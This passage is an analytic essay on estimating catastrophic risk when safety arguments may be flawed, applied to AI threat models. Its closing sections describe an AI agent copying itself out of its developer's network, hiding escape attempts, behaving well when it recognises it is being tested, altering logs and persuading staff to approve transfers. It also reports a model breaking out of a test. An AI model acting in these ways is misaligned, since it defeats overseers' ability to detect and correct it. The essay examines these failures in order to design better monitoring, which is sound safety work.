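Ord and colleagues give the sceptic's worry a mathematical form. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they calculate it on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The actual probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a causal model puts the risk at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has missed a path, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it has. Then

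P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

or about 11 in a million. The risk is 11 times the model's figure, and 91 per cent of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. This affects what is worth improving:

| Change | Total risk per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0 |
| Engineers make the modelled path ten times safer | 10.1 |
| A barrier fails and the modelled risk rises fivefold | 15.0 |
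| Analysts halve the chance of a missing path | 6.0 |

An indicator on the modelled path would correctly show the fivefold rise, but total risk would rise by only 36 per cent. Analysts would reduce the risk far more by searching for missing paths than by refining the figures for the path they have already modelled.

Causal models sometimes lack important paths even in well-understood sciences. In 1954 American physicists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

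Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be unsound by starting from the retraction rate of biomedical papers, which would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Even 1 per cent seems too low for risk assessments, given that teams studying the same chemical plant produced estimates more than 1,000 times apart.

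But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety analysis had overlooked a selection effect. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. When the researchers corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one. The chance of disaster given a flaw can therefore be very small, and it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

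The formula is mainly useful for showing what someone would have to believe to accept a risk, though a sceptic could object that both new numbers are opinions, so it only moves the problem again. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of that quality had a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low without further argument.

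Very small probabilities deserve little trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure can describe the risk only if the safety argument is correct, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is greater than that.

As a remedy, Ord and colleagues recommend using several arguments that fail for different reasons. The collider's safety analysis used three. First, any black holes would quickly evaporate. Second, if they did not, they would probably also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that the Earth had survived. Third, if both of those arguments failed, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed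 dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, both are flawed one time in 10,000. But if they share an assumption with a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, both fail at least one time in 200.

### The part of the model that nobody designed

Refinery engineers can trace a causal model through the plant itself because they have the plant's drawings. An AI threat model mostly describes the world outside the AI system, such as who the attackers are, what they lack and which defences they meet. It represents the system by a test score, without modelling how the system works internally.

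Touzet and colleagues explain that developers "grow" today's AI models from data and computing power instead of assembling them from parts they understand. This undermines a method that other industries use for their worst hazards. A nuclear engineer, for example, chooses a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, and shows that the reactor would survive each one. Touzet and colleagues consider this unworkable for advanced AI because a general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to write a complete list, it may find ways around safety rules, and developers cannot directly test a catastrophic loss of control.

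The capability estimate that goes into the causal model is also less certain than a benchmark score suggests. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every benchmark result depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, usually an unstated one. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise that involves finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. The failure is reassuring if either skill would have been enough to pass, because the model probably has neither. But if the exercise requires both, the model may still have one of them, and a criminal may need help with only that one.

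Most benchmarks simply average a model's results. This way of scoring comes from tests of people, and it assumes that errors are random and cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson show why the assumption fails for AI by adding some terms:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Asking more questions reduces only the random error. If a model would solve 60 per cent of a set of tasks under ideal conditions, but the evaluators' instructions lower its score by 20 points, a thousand repetitions will give a very precise estimate of 40 per cent instead of 60.

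A related problem arises when researchers infer a model's aims from its behaviour. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that incompatible accounts of something hidden can fit the same observations. If doctors record 1,000 cases of a disease, there may have been 2,000 infections of which they detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. Data from more hospitals would not settle which is true if their detection rate were also unknown. Likewise, a model that never attempts sabotage in tests may have no wish to, or it may recognise the tests and wait. If both kinds of model would behave perfectly in every test, more tests of that kind cannot distinguish them. The paper concludes that researchers need a different kind of evidence or a good reason to rule out one of the explanations.

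Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model, could supply that evidence. It could also trace how an ability or an aim produces a score, which is the kind of study Borsboom and colleagues call for. In 2025, Touzet and colleagues described its results as limited. Researchers have since become better at translating a model's internal activity into text, but they still cannot fully explain a model's mechanisms. The translated text is itself an indicator that needs validation. Researchers can at least test the link between the text and the activity, for example by suppressing activity translated as suspicion of a test and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

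Touzet and colleagues also want research into AI systems that developers could prove safe, because they believe the probability of the worst harms must be zero. No proof can achieve that under Ord and colleagues' formula. A proof makes P(X | A) zero, but the second term still includes the possibility that the developers proved the wrong property or described the world incorrectly. A proof would still be valuable if it made the second term much smaller.

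Opacity does not rule out mechanistic justification. Banks cannot know what their employees are thinking, but they still limit fraud by requiring two signatures on large payments. This control works without a theory of the clerks' minds, though it assumes that the clerks are not colluding and that neither can forge the other's signature.

### When the move is a gain

In the three-barrier calculation, moving the validation problem reduces the number of trials from 3 million to 900 only if three conditions hold.

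The links must be easier to observe than the outcome. If nobody can test the third barrier, a cautious engineer has to assume it always fails. The 600 trials of the other two then support a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Testing the whole system 600 times could not establish a risk anywhere near as low as 1 in 10,000. A causal model can therefore be worth having even when one of its links is a guess, provided nobody treats the guess as data.

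The links must not share errors. If we don't assume that the barriers fail independently, 900 successful tests of single barriers show only that all three fail together less than about one time in 300. Assuming independence makes that upper limit more than 3,000 times lower.

Analysts must also account for every path to the accident, because tests of three barriers are irrelevant to an accident that bypasses them. They can do this without listing the paths if every path passes through the same point. For example, flammable vapour must escape from a refinery's pipes and vessels before it can form a cloud outside them, so a count of escapes covers every route to a vapour-cloud explosion, including routes that no engineer has imagined. The count does not cover explosions inside a vessel, and it may give no warning of a vapour-cloud explosion, because a vessel can burst without leaking first.

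### An attack on a water company

The conditions give a fairly encouraging result for the threat model in which AI helps someone without security training attack a water company. Much of the chain is easy to observe. Criminals break into companies often enough for investigators to count the cases, volunteers can attack a copy of the network with and without AI, and staff can practise running the pumps by hand. Only the last step, in which many people lose their water or fall ill, is too rare to count.

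A test score that understates the AI model's ability introduces the same large error into every step in which the AI helps, so an analyst should treat those steps as a single link. The manual controls on the pumps are a separate link, because they work equally well however capable the AI is.

Nobody can list every way into the network, but an attacker who uses it to cut off the water must interfere with the pumps or valves, and one who uses it to contaminate the water must interfere with the treatment equipment. A measure of how quickly the company's staff can take back control of this equipment by hand is therefore relevant whether the attacker got in through an unrepaired flaw, a stolen password or some unknown method. The causal model justifies this indicator better than it justifies the AI model's score on hacking exercises.

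The AI developer cannot rely on the drill, however. Its model could help attack thousands of organisations, some without manual controls, and there is no single point that all those attacks must pass through. The developer still has to depend on the score and on a threat model that may be missing an attack path.

### An agent that escapes

Suppose that an AI agent doing research inside the company that built it copies itself to outside computers and keeps running without permission. The company can observe some of the links in this causal chain too. It can test whether the agent can copy itself, time its staff in shutdown drills, and count the agent's attempts to break out of tests. OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test and attacked another company.

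The hardest link to observe is whether the agent would try to escape when it expected nobody to notice. The company's records contain only detected attempts. If the count falls from 20 a month to five, the agent may be making fewer attempts or hiding more of them. The count of infections has the same ambiguity.

Shared errors are also much more serious than independent ones. Suppose a company tests an agent's abilities, tests its behaviour and monitors its work, and each check would miss a dangerous agent one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent can tell when it is being watched and behaves well enough to pass all three. The chance of missing it then rises to about 5.1 per cent, which is 51 times as high. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would hardly change this figure.

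Barnett and Thiergart warned that an AI model may find paths that no human would, but the agent still has to run on some computer and move its files over some network. The company can limit how much data leaves its network and look for computing work that nobody can account for, without needing a theory of what the agent wants. Outbound data and unexplained computing work are the best candidates for indicators that a causal model could justify.

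They are weaker than the drill at the water company, because the agent may be able to interfere with the measurement, for example by altering a log or persuading an employee to approve a transfer. The company can ask security staff, or another AI model, to try to get data past the controls. If they succeed, the company has found a real weakness, but if they fail, it has learned only that the controls stop attackers about as capable as the testers, and the agent may be more capable.
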